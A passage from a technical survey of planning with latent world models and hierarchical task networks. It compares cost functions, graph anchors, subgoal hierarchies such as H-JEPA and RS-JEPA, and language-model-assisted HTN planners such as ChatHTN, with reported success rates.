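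Yu and Ye found that a learned cost function did help on Push-T, and the disagreement is probably partly because their goals were farther away, at 75 steps. In Li and colleagues' tests, latent distance already solved 88% of Push-T tasks with goals 25 steps away, and learned cost functions brought no significant gain. With goals 50 steps away, combining latent distance with a learned estimate of the task state raised success from 40% to 53%. Latent distance is therefore a sensible first choice for short manipulation tasks, and a learned cost function becomes more useful for more distant goals.

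Other methods keep the plain distance but change how the embeddings are trained. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* adjusts the embeddings so that the distance better reflects selected differences between task states, and another method straightens the paths that recordings trace through latent space. Both require retraining the world model or continuing its training, whereas a new cost function can be added to a finished model.

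Reaching distant goals also depends on more than the measure of closeness. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) keeps the same planner but has it search over short, learned action sequences, so that the plans it considers resemble what the world model saw in training. Average success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%.

### Aiming at a nearby state on a recorded route

Latent distance works at short range, so a planner can still use it by aiming at a state closer than the goal. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) first tested where the distance fails. They linked recorded frames into a graph, picked a state some number of links from a goal, and took two of its neighbours, only one of which was a link closer to the goal. They then checked whether that neighbour had the lower latent distance. In a medium-sized maze, it did 99%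 of the time when the state was one link from the goal, and 59% of the time when it was six links away. A goal 200 steps away was 34 links away.

They call this loss of direction a failure of range. The loss also occurred with raw pixels and several pretrained image encoders, so LeWorldModel's training can't be the only cause. Yu and Ye's equation holds for any lists of numbers, so it doesn't depend on that training either.

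Manipulation tasks showed a different problem, which Sakib and colleagues call a failure of focus. A robot arm fills much more of the image than the object it moves. In nine simulated tasks, moving the hand by 5 cm raised the cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object out of place. A planner can therefore match the arm's pose in the goal image without moving the object. Even replacing the world model with a perfect simulator did not help.

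The remedy builds a graph whose nodes are recorded frames. Links join consecutive frames in a recording, and frames from different recordings if their embeddings are at most about one move apart. At each planning step, the program finds the shortest path to the goal and targets the node six moves ahead, called the anchor. It scores each plan by its closest approach to the anchor, because the agent should pass through the anchor, not stop there. The world model needs no further training, and building the graph for the medium maze took 51 seconds.

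| Task | Distance to goal | LeWorldModel's planner | With graph anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 200 steps | 13% | 85% |
| Large maze | 400 steps | 8% | 87% |
| Push-T | 150 steps | 5% | 71% |

In the medium maze, a search aimed at the distant goal still reached only 28%, even with twice the horizon and more than three times as many samples.

The Push-T result required different settings from the mazes. With the maze settings, success was 30%, because the shortest paths jumped between recordings in which the block was in different places, and no push connected them. Sakib and colleagues gave such jumps three times the weight of a recorded move and placed the anchor two moves ahead. The path then followed real pushes, in which the arm and the block move together. But these settings reached only 13% in the large maze, so a builder has to choose settings to suit the kind of task.

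Graph anchors also need recordings that cover the route, though in the medium maze 1% of the recordings was enough for 63% success. On a cube task, the method reached 39%, compared with 53% for a planner that follows a single recording but has to know in advance how many steps away the goal is. A recorded route can't produce a delicate grasp if the world model fails to predict the first contact.

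### Moves that can't be undone

In the three-block problem, every action has an exact opposite. The hand can put down what it picked up and unstack what it stacked, so the shortest plan from one state to another is as long as the shortest plan back. Many real situations aren't like this. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can cross thin ice to reach its goal. The direct route takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls through and is stuck until the 50-step episode ends. The average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, so a 20-step detour is better.

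Latent distance is symmetric, which means that it is the same from a to b as from b to a. So is the cost that Yu and Ye train, and Singh averages over both orders to make the learned time symmetric too. Chowdhury and colleagues show what this implies for the ice. Falling takes one step, so a symmetric measure of time also puts the fallen agent one step from where it stood on the ice. By the triangle inequality,

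d(fallen, goal) ≤ d(fallen, ice) + d(ice, goal) ≤ 1 + d(ice, goal)

The fall therefore adds at most one step to the cost, although the agent can never reach the goal. Kobanda and Radji (2026), in *Intrinsic-Energy Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Induce Quasimetric Spaces*, prove more generally that a symmetric cost cannot represent one-way moves if it is finite exactly when the second state can be reached from the first. Symmetry would make the cost finite in both directions, so every route would need a way back.

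The alternative is a quasimetric, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the two directions. In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) proved that the lowest possible cost of getting from any state to any other is always a quasimetric, and showed how to learn it from recordings. Training pushes random pairs of states as far apart as possible but keeps consecutive states at most one step apart. The triangle inequality then limits every other distance to the length of the shortest recorded path between the two states. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain sets the final distance.

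Chowdhury and colleagues use a network of the form

d(z, z′) = ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ + max_i max(0, h_i(z) − h_i(z′))

where f and h are two outputs of the network. The first term is symmetric and the second is not. Suppose that one of the numbers in h is 0 on the ice and at the goal, and 40 after a fall. Falling then adds nothing to the second term, while getting from the fallen state to the goal adds 40. The training needs no labels for accidents. No recording shows an agent climbing out, so nothing stops the training from pushing that distance up.

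An asymmetric cost helps only if the planner can predict the fall. A world model that predicts a single outcome averages crossing and falling into a state that resembles neither. Chowdhury and colleagues added a small network that samples eight possible futures for each plan, and averaged the cost over them. On four navigation and reaching tasks with irreversible accidents, this planner succeeded in 88.9% of episodes with the asymmetric cost, 61.1% with a symmetric cost and 61.9% with latent distance. With the asymmetric cost but only one predicted future, it succeeded in 67.9%.

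Asymmetric costs can also help where every move can be undone. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, trained encoders so that the distance between two embeddings approximates the cost of getting from one state to the other. Planning with a quasimetric, which can be asymmetric, succeeded more often than planning with a Euclidean distance in two versions of a task with a wall and a door (71% against 63%, and 96% against 94%) and in a maze (63% against 49%). They found this advantage even where the true cost is symmetric, and attribute it to a more flexible network. Better results with an asymmetric cost therefore do not prove that the network has learned which moves are irreversible. Distances to faraway goals remained inaccurate in their models too, partly because the training data contains few pairs of distant states.

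The number of steps the agent has left also matters, because a state that can be reached eventually may still be useless to a planner that looks only 25 steps ahead. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) trains a network to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps, taking into account which state comes first.

Because the training learns from what is missing in the recordings, it can't distinguish an impossible return from one that nobody recorded. The learned distance is also optimistic when outcomes depend on chance. It reflects the shortest recorded path, so from the near edge of the ice it assumes a successful crossing. The sampled futures correct this only if the fall happens within the five model steps that the planner usually looks ahead.

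The method also failed on manipulation. When a block could fall into a pit, it succeeded in 13.5% of episodes, compared with 37.5% for LeWorldModel's original planner, which pushes straight across. The safe route first moves the robot away from its position in the goal image, and five model steps are too few for the detour to bring it closer to the goal. When a cube could slip into a hole, the method succeeded in 0.5% of episodes, because the cube's position barely changes the embedding.

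## Choosing subgoals that the planner can reach

Sakib and colleagues used recorded states as subgoals. Other systems get theirs from a world model that predicts further ahead, a network trained on demonstrations, or a language model that writes them in words. A subgoal helps only if the planner can reach it from its current state, and planners often can't reach learned subgoals.

### How far ahead a world model can guide a planner

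Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar measured how far ahead a world model's predictions still rank good actions above bad ones (*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, 2026). They built world models on five frozen image and video encoders and tested them on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. The test starts at a moment in an expert's successful run and compares the expert's next five steps with 100 random action sequences. The world model predicts the states that each sequence leads to, and the test scores the sequence by how close any of those states comes to a target image from later in the expert's run. The plannable range is the farthest target at which, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences beat the expert's.

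This range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the expert needs 16 to 53 steps to finish a task. With the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, 0.5% of the random sequences beat the expert's when the target was five steps ahead, 5% at ten steps and 33% at twenty, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A predictor with 81 times as many parameters was more accurate but didn't extend the planner's range. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps increased the range from five to ten steps, but longer rollouts brought no further gain. Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the world model with the simulator itself, a perfect predictor. The planner still looked five steps ahead, and its success fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. With the learned world model, success at twenty steps was 40%, so prediction errors hardly mattered at that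 distance.

The planner fails because it rolls out only five steps, and no five-step sequence reaches the target. It therefore has to compare states by their distance to the target, which is as poor a guide here as latent distance is in the mazes. A larger search doesn't help. On three tasks where the planner had failed in all 60 episodes, it still failed in all 60 with ten times as many candidates.

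A builder can make the rollout longer or bring the target closer. Alrasheed and colleagues tried both on sixteen tasks:

| Steps the planner looks ahead | New images during the task | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | image of the finished task | 23% |
| 5 | after every step | image of the finished task | 30% |
| 30, same computation | after every step | image of the finished task | 47% |
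| 30, six times the computation | after every step | image of the finished task | 52% |
| 5 | after every step | expert's state five steps ahead | 76% |

To keep the computation equal, the third planner tried 17 long sequences per round instead of 100 short ones. Nearby subgoals worked best by a wide margin, but they came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot in use doesn't have. They also needed a trained world model. In a smaller comparison with the same subgoals, the planner succeeded in 76% of episodes with the trained predictor and in 0.8% with an untrained one.

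### A stack of world models that sets its own subgoals

H-JEPA, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, takes its subgoals from its own upper levels. The lowest level is LeWorldModel, and one step there covers five environment steps. Level 2 takes every second embedding from level 1 and maps it into a latent space of its own. It also merges the two actions in between into one vector, called a macro-action. One step at level 2 therefore covers ten environment steps, and one step at level 3 covers twenty. All levels train together, each on predicting its own next embedding. Planning runs from the top down:

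1. The encoders turn the current image and the goal image into embeddings at every level.
2. The top level searches for macro-actions whose final predicted embedding is closest to the goal's.
3. The first predicted embedding of that plan becomes the subgoal for the level below.
4. The level below searches for its own actions that lead to the subgoal. This repeats down to level 1, which produces real actions.
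5. The robot carries out the first part of the plan and then replans, as with LeWorldModel alone.

In step 4, level 1 minimises

‖E₂(ẑ) − g‖²

where ẑ is the embedding it predicts, E₂ is the encoder of level 2 and g is the subgoal. The comparison takes place in the upper level's space, so the subgoal fixes only what that level keeps. In the maze, this is mainly the robot's position, so any leg pose will do.

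On AntMaze, the flat planner succeeded in 18% of episodes, two-level H-JEPA in 39%, and three-level H-JEPA in 73%. Yu and Ye ran the same tasks with the flat planner and their learned cost, which adds 0.18 million parameters to the world model, compared with 21.6 million for three-level H-JEPA.

| Task | Flat planner, learned cost | H-JEPA, 2 levels | H-JEPA, 3 levels | H-JEPA, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
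| AntMaze | 58.7% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| FourRoom | 78.7% | 81.3% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| Push-T | 51.3% | 45.3% | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Cube | 63.3% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Average | 63.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% | 49.8% |

Three-level H-JEPA and the learned cost had similar averages, but H-JEPA was clearly better on the two navigation tasks and much worse on Push-T. With the best depth chosen for each task, H-JEPA would average about 69%. For object handling, the learned cost is the first choice that requires fewer resources, and it did at least as well as H-JEPA at any depth.

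The failure on Push-T probably comes from its short recordings, which average 125 environment steps. Each training sample has to fit inside one recording, and adding levels lengthens the samples by an amount that can be calculated before training. The top level trains on four consecutive states, and each level below needs (n − 1) × 2 + 1 states to supply n states to the level above. Three levels therefore need 13 states at the bottom, which span 61 steps, and four levels need 25, which span 121. As a result, three-level H-JEPA used 58% of the transitions that the flat model used in each pass through the data, and the four-level version used 14%.

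Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gain on AntMaze came from splitting the task in time or from the more abstract cost. A flat planner that measured its goal cost in the upper levels' spaces reached at most 22% success with the three-level model, compared with 73% for the full hierarchy, so splitting the task in time seems to matter more. The separate spaces matter too, because a hierarchy of the same depth in which all levels share one latent space reached only a little over half of H-JEPA's success. However, the choice of cost may matter more than the flat-planner test suggests. Yu and Ye found that a cost trained on the order of states did far better on AntMaze (59%) than a cost borrowed from H-JEPA's upper levels. They plan to combine their cost with a hierarchy, which could show whether the two gains add up.

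### When the planner cannot reach its subgoals

Adding a higher planning level to a trained world model can make planning worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) kept LeWorldModel fixed and trained a second model to predict the effects of macro-actions. The upper level searched for macro-actions that would end near the goal, and the first state it predicted along the way became the lower planner's subgoal. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, the flat planner succeeded in 52.7% of episodes and the hierarchy in 38.7%. Using true future states from the recordings as subgoals raised success to 73.3%. The lower planner could therefore follow good subgoals, but the upper level was not proposing them.

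The search found macro-actions for which the upper-level model predicts a nearly perfect finish by way of a bad intermediate state, and the robot has to head for that intermediate state. With macro-actions from a recording, the model's prediction error was 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the second, compared with 0.347 and 0.011 for those the search chose. The images that Caselli and colleagues decoded from the search's subgoals were blurred and didn't show positions that the robot and the block could reach. During training, the model had seen only macro-actions from real recordings, but the search could try any vector.

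The remedy was to generate the planner's candidates by making small changes to macro-actions from the training recordings, which kept the search close to real behaviour. This raised success from 38.7% to 48.7% for goals 50 steps away, and from 15.3% to 32.7% for goals 75 steps away, where the flat planner reached 18.0%. Planning the whole list of subgoals once and then following it raised success further for the nearer goals, to 64.0%, but lowered it to 22.0% for the farther goals, presumably because the planner can't correct an early mistake in a longer list.

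These figures are the best of many settings, and they come mainly from one task and one small world model. With a larger world model, the method that Caselli and colleagues adapted does much better on Push-T. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the source of that method, also reports that a real robot arm could use it to pick and place objects and open drawers from a single goal image, while the flat planner failed. Success still fell as the tasks became longer.

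### Learning subgoals from demonstrations

A goal image shows how a task ends but not which steps lead there. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a separate network to predict the next subgoal from the current embedding and a description of the task, so the planner doesn't need a goal image. This network learns from demonstration videos without recorded actions. The world model learns from other recordings, which contain actions but no task labels and may be noisy. The system plans toward the first predicted subgoal, 15 to 25 environment steps away, and then predicts new ones.

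Masip and colleagues tested two versions, one that predicts the average next subgoal and one that samples from the likely ones. They compared both with planners that receive a goal image and with Diffusion Policy, a network that learns actions directly from the same demonstrations with the action labels included.

| Method | Push-T (share of target covered) | LIBERO-Goal (10 kitchen tasks) | Basement (robot walks to a named object) |
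|---|---|---|---|
| Flat planner with goal image | 0.15 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Two-level planner with goal image | 0.41 | 5.3% | 29.3% |
| FF-JEPA, average subgoal | 0.82 | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| FF-JEPA, sampled subgoals | 0.76 | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.86 | 94.5% | 65.2% |

The planners with goal images had no demonstrations to learn from, and on LIBERO-Goal they also started from different states, so the size of the gap isn't very informative. The comparison with Diffusion Policy is fairer and shows that a world model can replace the action labels. Masip and colleagues ran all of these experiments in simulation and didn't test tasks missing from the demonstrations.

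Each training subgoal is realistic because it comes from a demonstration that passed through it, but it may still be out of reach from a state that no demonstrator was in. In Basement, the robot sometimes got stuck against a wall, and the version that predicts the average subgoal then kept proposing the same one. The sampling version proposed a different subgoal each time until one led the robot away from the wall.

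The world model matters as much as the subgoals, and even perfect subgoals don't make up for a weak model. On LIBERO-Goal, FF-JEPA with average subgoals succeeded in 89.0% of episodes when the world model had also learned to infer actions from pairs of states, but in only 6.8% with LeWorldModel's kind of training. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's kind of training worked better. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) gave two planners perfect subgoals in a game world with long detours around obstacles. On one of the harder levels, the planner whose model had learned to predict subgoals and transitions together succeeded in 76% of episodes, compared with 46% for the other planner. On an even harder level, the rates were 39% and 15%.

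*SAGE* (2026) also predicts subgoals but uses each one both as the target and to guide which action sequences the planner tries first.

### Predicting where the lower planner ends up

He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, argue that the upper level of a hierarchy predicts the wrong thing. An ordinary upper level predicts how the world changes after a macro-action, even one that the lower planner would never carry out. Their system, RS-JEPA, instead predicts where the lower planner will end up if it is given a certain subgoal. They call this predictor a self-model:

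P(z, g, k) ≈ typical end state when level k − 1 starts at z and aims for g

For example, if a cup is blocking a drawer, an ordinary upper level may propose "drawer open" immediately, and the arm then pulls the drawer against the cup. A good self-model predicts that the arm will stop at the cup, so this subgoal scores lower than moving the cup aside first.

The self-model has to learn from failures. It is first trained on demonstrations, in which the demonstrator always reached the state used as the subgoal, so it predicts that every subgoal will be reached. He and colleagues prove that a hierarchy with such a self-model behaves like a flat planner, because the best-scoring plan has the final goal as its only subgoal. The system therefore attempts tasks, records where the lower planner stopped for each subgoal, and retrains the self-model. The system also treats each end state as if it had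 been the subgoal, since the lower planner evidently can reach it.

On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten longer tasks for a simulated robot arm, He and colleagues compared several sources of subgoals with the same lowest-level world model:

| Source of subgoals | Success |
|---|---|
| None (flat planner) | 11.6% |
| Self-model before any practice | 11.5% |
| World model that predicts the effects of macro-actions | 27.4% |
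| Self-model trained on imagined attempts | 31.3% |
| Recorded frames from a graph (Metro-WM) | 37.2% |
| Self-model trained on real attempts | 50.7% |
| States from a demonstration | 61.2% |

The second row agrees with the proof. The fourth row shows why the attempts have to be real. The search favours actions whose results the world model overestimates, so imagined attempts repeat the model's mistakes. Metro-WM's subgoals are real states, but some are too far away for the lower planner to reach. The advantage can disappear on shorter tasks, and Metro-WM was slightly ahead on the LIBERO-Object set (63.4% against 62.3%).

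On a real robot arm with a cup in front of the drawer, RS-JEPA succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, Metro-WM in 7 and the flat planner in 3. Across six tasks, RS-JEPA succeeded in 26 of 120 trials before practice and 64 after it. The practice takes many episodes, about 10,000 for each set of simulated tasks and 360 on the real robot.

He and colleagues also ran FF-JEPA on their own world model, where it reached 39.1% on LIBERO-Goal, compared with the 89.0% that Masip and colleagues report. The test conditions also differed, but a gap this large is another reason to test a subgoal method with the world model it will be used with.

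### How far a hierarchy can reach

He and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a hierarchy reaches every goal within

H × M^K

steps, where H is the number of steps the lowest level looks ahead, M is the number of subgoals in each plan, and K is the number of upper levels. Take H = 5, M = 4 and K = 2. The lowest level covers 5 steps. The level above it can string together four such stretches and covers 4 × 5 = 20 steps. The top level can string together four stretches of 20 and covers 80.

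The amount of computation grows much more slowly. With RS-JEPA's search settings (64 candidates for 3 rounds at each upper level, 48 candidates for 3 rounds at the lowest), one decision in this example takes at most

2 × 64 × 3 × 4 + 48 × 3 × 5 = 2,256

predictions. A flat planner that looks 80 steps ahead with 48 candidates for 3 rounds needs 48 × 3 × 80 = 11,520, and 48 candidates are very few for a sequence that long.

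The proof assumes that every action has exactly one outcome, that the world model is perfect, that each search finds the best plan, that the self-models correctly predict the lower planner's end states, and that the system can express any state as a subgoal. Real systems don't fully meet these assumptions. RS-JEPA uses three subgoals per plan, so each added level should triple its reach. On LIBERO-Long, the farthest distance at which it succeeded half the time was 27 steps with no upper level, 61 with one, 109 with two and 179 with three, an average increase of 1.9 times per level. If each upper level in the example fell short by the same proportion, two upper levels would reach about 32 steps instead of 80.

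### Checking a subgoal before using it

The distance to the subgoal should match the length of the rollout. For all five encoders that Alrasheed and colleagues tested, the scores of different action sequences differed most when the target lay exactly at the end of the rollout. Their range test can also show in advance where a planner will work. They predicted at least 95% success on tasks where the test gave a range above zero and at most 30% on the others, and were right for seven of eight new tasks. The test needs recordings of successful runs but doesn't require moving the robot.

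A proposed subgoal should also resemble a real state. A builder can check this by decoding the subgoal into an image, as Caselli and colleagues did, or by measuring its distance to the nearest recorded embedding. Either check can catch the blurred, impossible targets that an unrestricted search produces, but neither shows whether the robot can reach the subgoal from its current state.

The planner can check whether a subgoal is reachable by searching for a route to it inside the world model and measuring the remaining distance. FF-JEPA does this with several sampled subgoals and follows the plan with the lowest final cost. The benefit was small. On LIBERO-Goal, success rose from 79.0% with one sample to 84.5% with eight, and in Basement it fell slightly. The check uses the same world model as the planner, so it misses that model's mistakes.

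Real attempts are the better evidence. A system can log each subgoal with the state where the lower planner stopped, then train a model on this log to predict the end state. If the predicted state is far from the subgoal, the planner will probably miss it. In the proof, if a correct self-model predicts a miss, the chance of success is at most one half. RS-JEPA also compares five slightly different versions of the prediction and lowers a subgoal's score when they disagree. Removing this penalty reduced success on LIBERO-Long only from 50.7% to 49.0%, so a builder can leave it out at first. Two simpler rules are worth copying. If intermediate subgoals don't improve the predicted result, RS-JEPA passes the goal itself to the lower level. If the lower level hasn't reached a subgoal within a fixed number of steps, the upper level chooses a new one.

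A subgoal can pass all of these checks and still be a bad choice. In the three-block problem, stacking B on C first is easy but makes the whole plan longer. The planner therefore also has to estimate how far it will be from the goal after reaching the subgoal. RS-JEPA does this by scoring a chain of subgoals on its predicted end state. When the state is a list of facts with known rules, a classical planner can check both reachability and remaining distance by searching for a plan to the subgoal and another from there to the goal.

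## Breaking a task into an explicit tree

H-JEPA and RS-JEPA find subgoals by searching among learned vectors, which people can't read directly. A designer who knows how a task breaks down can instead write it as a tree, with the whole task at the top and executable actions at the bottom. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner expands this tree using written rules. Less rigid designs let a language model write the branches as it works.

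### Tasks, methods and actions

In an HTN, a primitive task is an action with preconditions and effects, such as stacking B on C. A compound task, such as building a tower, names a job but changes nothing by itself. A method gives one way to do a compound task. It consists of the task, the preconditions under which the method applies, and an ordered list of subtasks that take the task's place. Four methods are enough for the three-block problem:

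| Compound task | Method applies when | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Build x on y on z | always | table z; put y on z; put x on y |
| Table x | x is already on the table | none |
| Table x | x is on another block, x is clear, hand empty | unstack x; put x down |
| Put x on y | x is on the table, x and y are clear, hand empty | pick up x; stack x on y |

The planner keeps a list of pending tasks and always works on the first one. It replaces a compound task with the subtasks of a method that applies, and it applies an action to its record of the state. If it gets stuck, it goes back to an earlier choice and tries another method. For the three blocks, this produces the following tree:

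```
build A on B on C
├─ table C
│  ├─ unstack C from A
│  └─ put C down
├─ put B on C
│  ├─ pick up B
│  └─ stack B on C
└─ put A on B
   ├─ pick up A
   └─ stack A on B
```

The six actions, read from top to bottom, form the shortest plan. A planner that counts missing goal facts would start by picking up B. The HTN planner never starts that way because the first method puts "table C" before "put B on C", so A is already free when B goes onto C.

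The person who wrote the method already knew that the bottom block goes first, so the planner did not have to discover it. The four methods fail in other situations. If A starts on top of C, "table C" needs no action, and then no method for "put B on C" applies because C is covered. The planner reports failure, although a plan with six actions exists. A fifth method, which moves whatever is on y to the table before putting x there, fixes this case. The main obstacle to using HTN planning is that whoever writes the methods has to foresee every such case.

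### Asking a language model for the missing methods

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, let ChatGPT fill such gaps. Their planner works as follows:

1. It takes the first pending task. If the task is an action, the planner applies it, or backtracks if the preconditions don't hold.
2. If the task is compound, the planner tries the stored methods that apply.
3. If none of them leads to a plan, it sends ChatGPT the task, its preconditions and effects, the current state and the available actions, and asks for a breakdown. A second prompt turns the answer into a list of actions.
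4. It puts the new subtasks at the front of the list, followed by a verifier task. This is an action that changes nothing and is legal only if the compound task's intended effects now hold.
5. It continues with the next task and uses stored methods again wherever it can.

Compound tasks in an ordinary HTN have no effects of their own, so someone has to write those effects for steps 3 and 4. The planner also adds a verifier after stored methods, because methods that were correct on their own sometimes produced wrong plans when combined with ChatGPT's steps.

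ChatHTN's verifiers make it sound, meaning that every plan it returns follows the action rules and achieves each task on the list. They keep ChatGPT's wrong answers out of finished plans, though those answers can still waste time.

ChatHTN is sound, but it may not find a plan, because it may loop or ChatGPT may never give a usable answer. The program therefore gives up on a branch when the same task comes up again in the same state, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues allowed it five attempts per problem.

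The guarantee also depends on the rules being correct and complete. With the faulty pick-up rule in Ewing and Greenwald's domain, the planner can return a plan that stacks a block on itself. If the only listed effect of building the tower is "B on C", a half-built tower passes the check.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether earlier results last. Suppose the list contains two separate tasks, "put A on B" and then "put B on C". The planner can finish the first, take A off B to do the second, and stop with A on the table. Verification doesn't catch this, because each task was complete when its verifier ran. A single task with both facts as its effects avoids this problem.

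ChatHTN was tested on one problem in each of three domains (package delivery, a household robot, and search and rescue), with methods removed from a complete set. It found a plan within five attempts in every case, usually with one or two calls to ChatGPT. Gaps near the top of the tree were the hardest to fill. With no method for delivering a package, for example, the first three attempts failed and the fourth succeeded.

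### Turning the answers into methods

The original ChatHTN forgets each answer, so it asks again when the same task comes up with a different object. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, turn each verified answer into a method. Working backwards from the task's effects, the program computes what must hold before each action:

conditions before = (conditions after − facts the action adds) ∪ the action's preconditions

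Suppose ChatGPT answers "table C" with "unstack C from A, put C down". The effect is "C on the table". Putting C down adds that fact and requires "holding C", which unstacking C adds. Unstacking C requires "C on A", "C clear" and "hand empty". The program then replaces C and A with variables to produce the third method in the table above, which works for any block.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila removed one method at a time from two domains and ran ten random problems three times for each. Learning consistently reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT, by an amount that depends on how often a task recurs. For example, a problem with five survivors and no rescue method needs up to five calls without learning, but only one with learning if the first answer is correct and general enough. A call takes several seconds, while using a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds.

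Learning also maintained or raised the share of solved problems, because fewer calls mean fewer chances for a wrong answer. If each answer is correct 80% of the time, five independent answers are all correct only 33% of the time.

The learned methods are flat lists of actions. A method learned from an answer for a place with two survivors works only for two survivors, so a place with three requires a new call to ChatGPT. Success was also low when the top-level method was missing, because ChatGPT then had to write the whole plan, which can exceed 50 actions in the delivery domain.

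The next version of the system, ChatHTN+, lets the language model answer with compound tasks as well as actions. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, started it with no methods. It solved the two simpler domains but failed on medium and large problems in a factory domain and a delivery domain with disguised names, because it reached its limit of 30 prompts.

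The cause was splits that looked right for the current task but ruined the rest of the plan. For example, stacking B on C at the start passes the verifier for "put B on C" but buries A, which only becomes clear later. The planner can't identify which decision was wrong, so it undoes them one by one and queries the model again each time. In a log, this mistake shows up as a burst of calls for tasks the planner had already completed.

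Their remedy is a curriculum. The language model first solves very small problems and marks which actions carry out which task. A program checks each solution against the rules, cuts it into one exercise per task, and orders the exercises from the simplest task to the whole problem. With this curriculum, ChatHTN+ learned most of the necessary methods before the test. But in the simpler domains, preparing the curriculum used more tokens than it saved. With exercises written by an expert, ChatHTN+ needed no language model calls during the test.

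### Choosing between methods

Even with a complete set of methods, the planner has to choose among them, and a heuristic guides the choice by estimating how many actions remain. TDG, a standard heuristic, bases its estimate on the method that needs the fewest actions for each pending task. For "table C", that is the method for a block already on the table, which needs no actions, so TDG counts zero actions for this task even though C still stands on A.

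In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write better estimates as Python code. Each model wrote several candidates per domain, and the researchers removed those that crashed or ran out of time on the smallest problem. They tested the rest with the PyTrich planner on 180 problems in seven domains and compared the results with those of PANDA, the strongest HTN planner.

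| Planner | Heuristic | Problems solved (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTrich | TDG | 132 |
| PyTrich | counting facts and tasks that every plan must include | 130 |
| PyTrich | written by a language model, setup chosen in advance | 143 |
| PyTrich | written by a language model, best setup chosen afterwards | 155 |
| PANDA | its best heuristic | 153 |

The 155 is an upper limit, since nobody knows the best choice before running the problems. The 143 is more realistic because the model and the search algorithm are fixed in advance, but it is still slightly generous because it counts the best of that model's candidates on each problem. The standard heuristics' scores are also somewhat generous, because they count the best of three search algorithms.

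The gains were largest where the work a task requires depends on the state, which the easiest-method estimate doesn't account for. In Towers, at most one method applies in any state, so no heuristic could help. In the Robot domain, PyTrich solved 11 of 20 problems with every heuristic, while PANDA solved all 20, so the limit was probably PyTrich itself.

Of 928 candidate heuristics, 482 solved at least one problem. Using them is fairly safe because PyTrich never discards an option based on a heuristic. A bad estimate slows the search but can't produce an invalid plan.

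### Having a model write the whole hierarchy

Language models have done much worse when they had to write all the tasks, methods and actions in a formal language. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,270 planning problems in words and had it write each one in both PDDL and HDDL, which adds tasks and methods to PDDL. A program could read 33% of the PDDL answers and 40% of the HDDL answers, but only 20% of the PDDL answers and 1.3% of the HDDL answers were valid descriptions. A planner found a plan for 18% of the PDDL answers and 0.75% of the HDDL answers. On 600 Blocksworld problems, none of the HDDL answers were readable.

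The test is harder for HDDL because the problem texts describe actions and goals but no breakdown into subtasks, so the model had to invent one. The model also had only one attempt, with no error messages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old. The result is good evidence that hierarchies were harder for that model to write than flat rules, but weak evidence about what current models can do.

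### Giving an agent a tree in words

A language model that acts through tools can follow a task network written in plain sentences. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) built such a system, ProcLLM, in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*. For a travel booking, its tree splits the work into understanding the request, choosing the outbound flight, choosing the return flight and choosing a hotel. The agent sees one subtask at a time and can read and write files. A second language model call decides whether the subtask is complete. The methods have no preconditions, and no symbolic rules check the result, so ProcLLM has no guarantee like ChatHTN's.

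The baseline was the same agent with one task describing the finished result. This table shows the share of 43 travel requests that each model completed up to a given step:

| Model | Task network | Outbound flight | Return flight | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B | none | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 70B | written by people | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| GPT-oss-120B | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | written by people | 81% | 60% | 40% |

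In a blocks world with up to nine blocks, GPT-oss-120B succeeded about 70% of the time with a hand-written network and less than 5% of the time without one. GPT-oss-20B with the network did better than the 120B model without it. A network written by Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped, though its results were mixed compared with the hand-written one.

Part of this gain has little to do with splitting the task. Without a network, GPT-oss-120B often alternated between reading the request and the rules until it ran out of its 100 steps, because it never took notes. Hsiao and colleagues report that adding "have notes on the request and problem specification" to the goal eases the problem in domains such as the blocks world. A better one-sentence goal is therefore worth trying before writing a tree.

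### ReAcTree: agents that grow a tree

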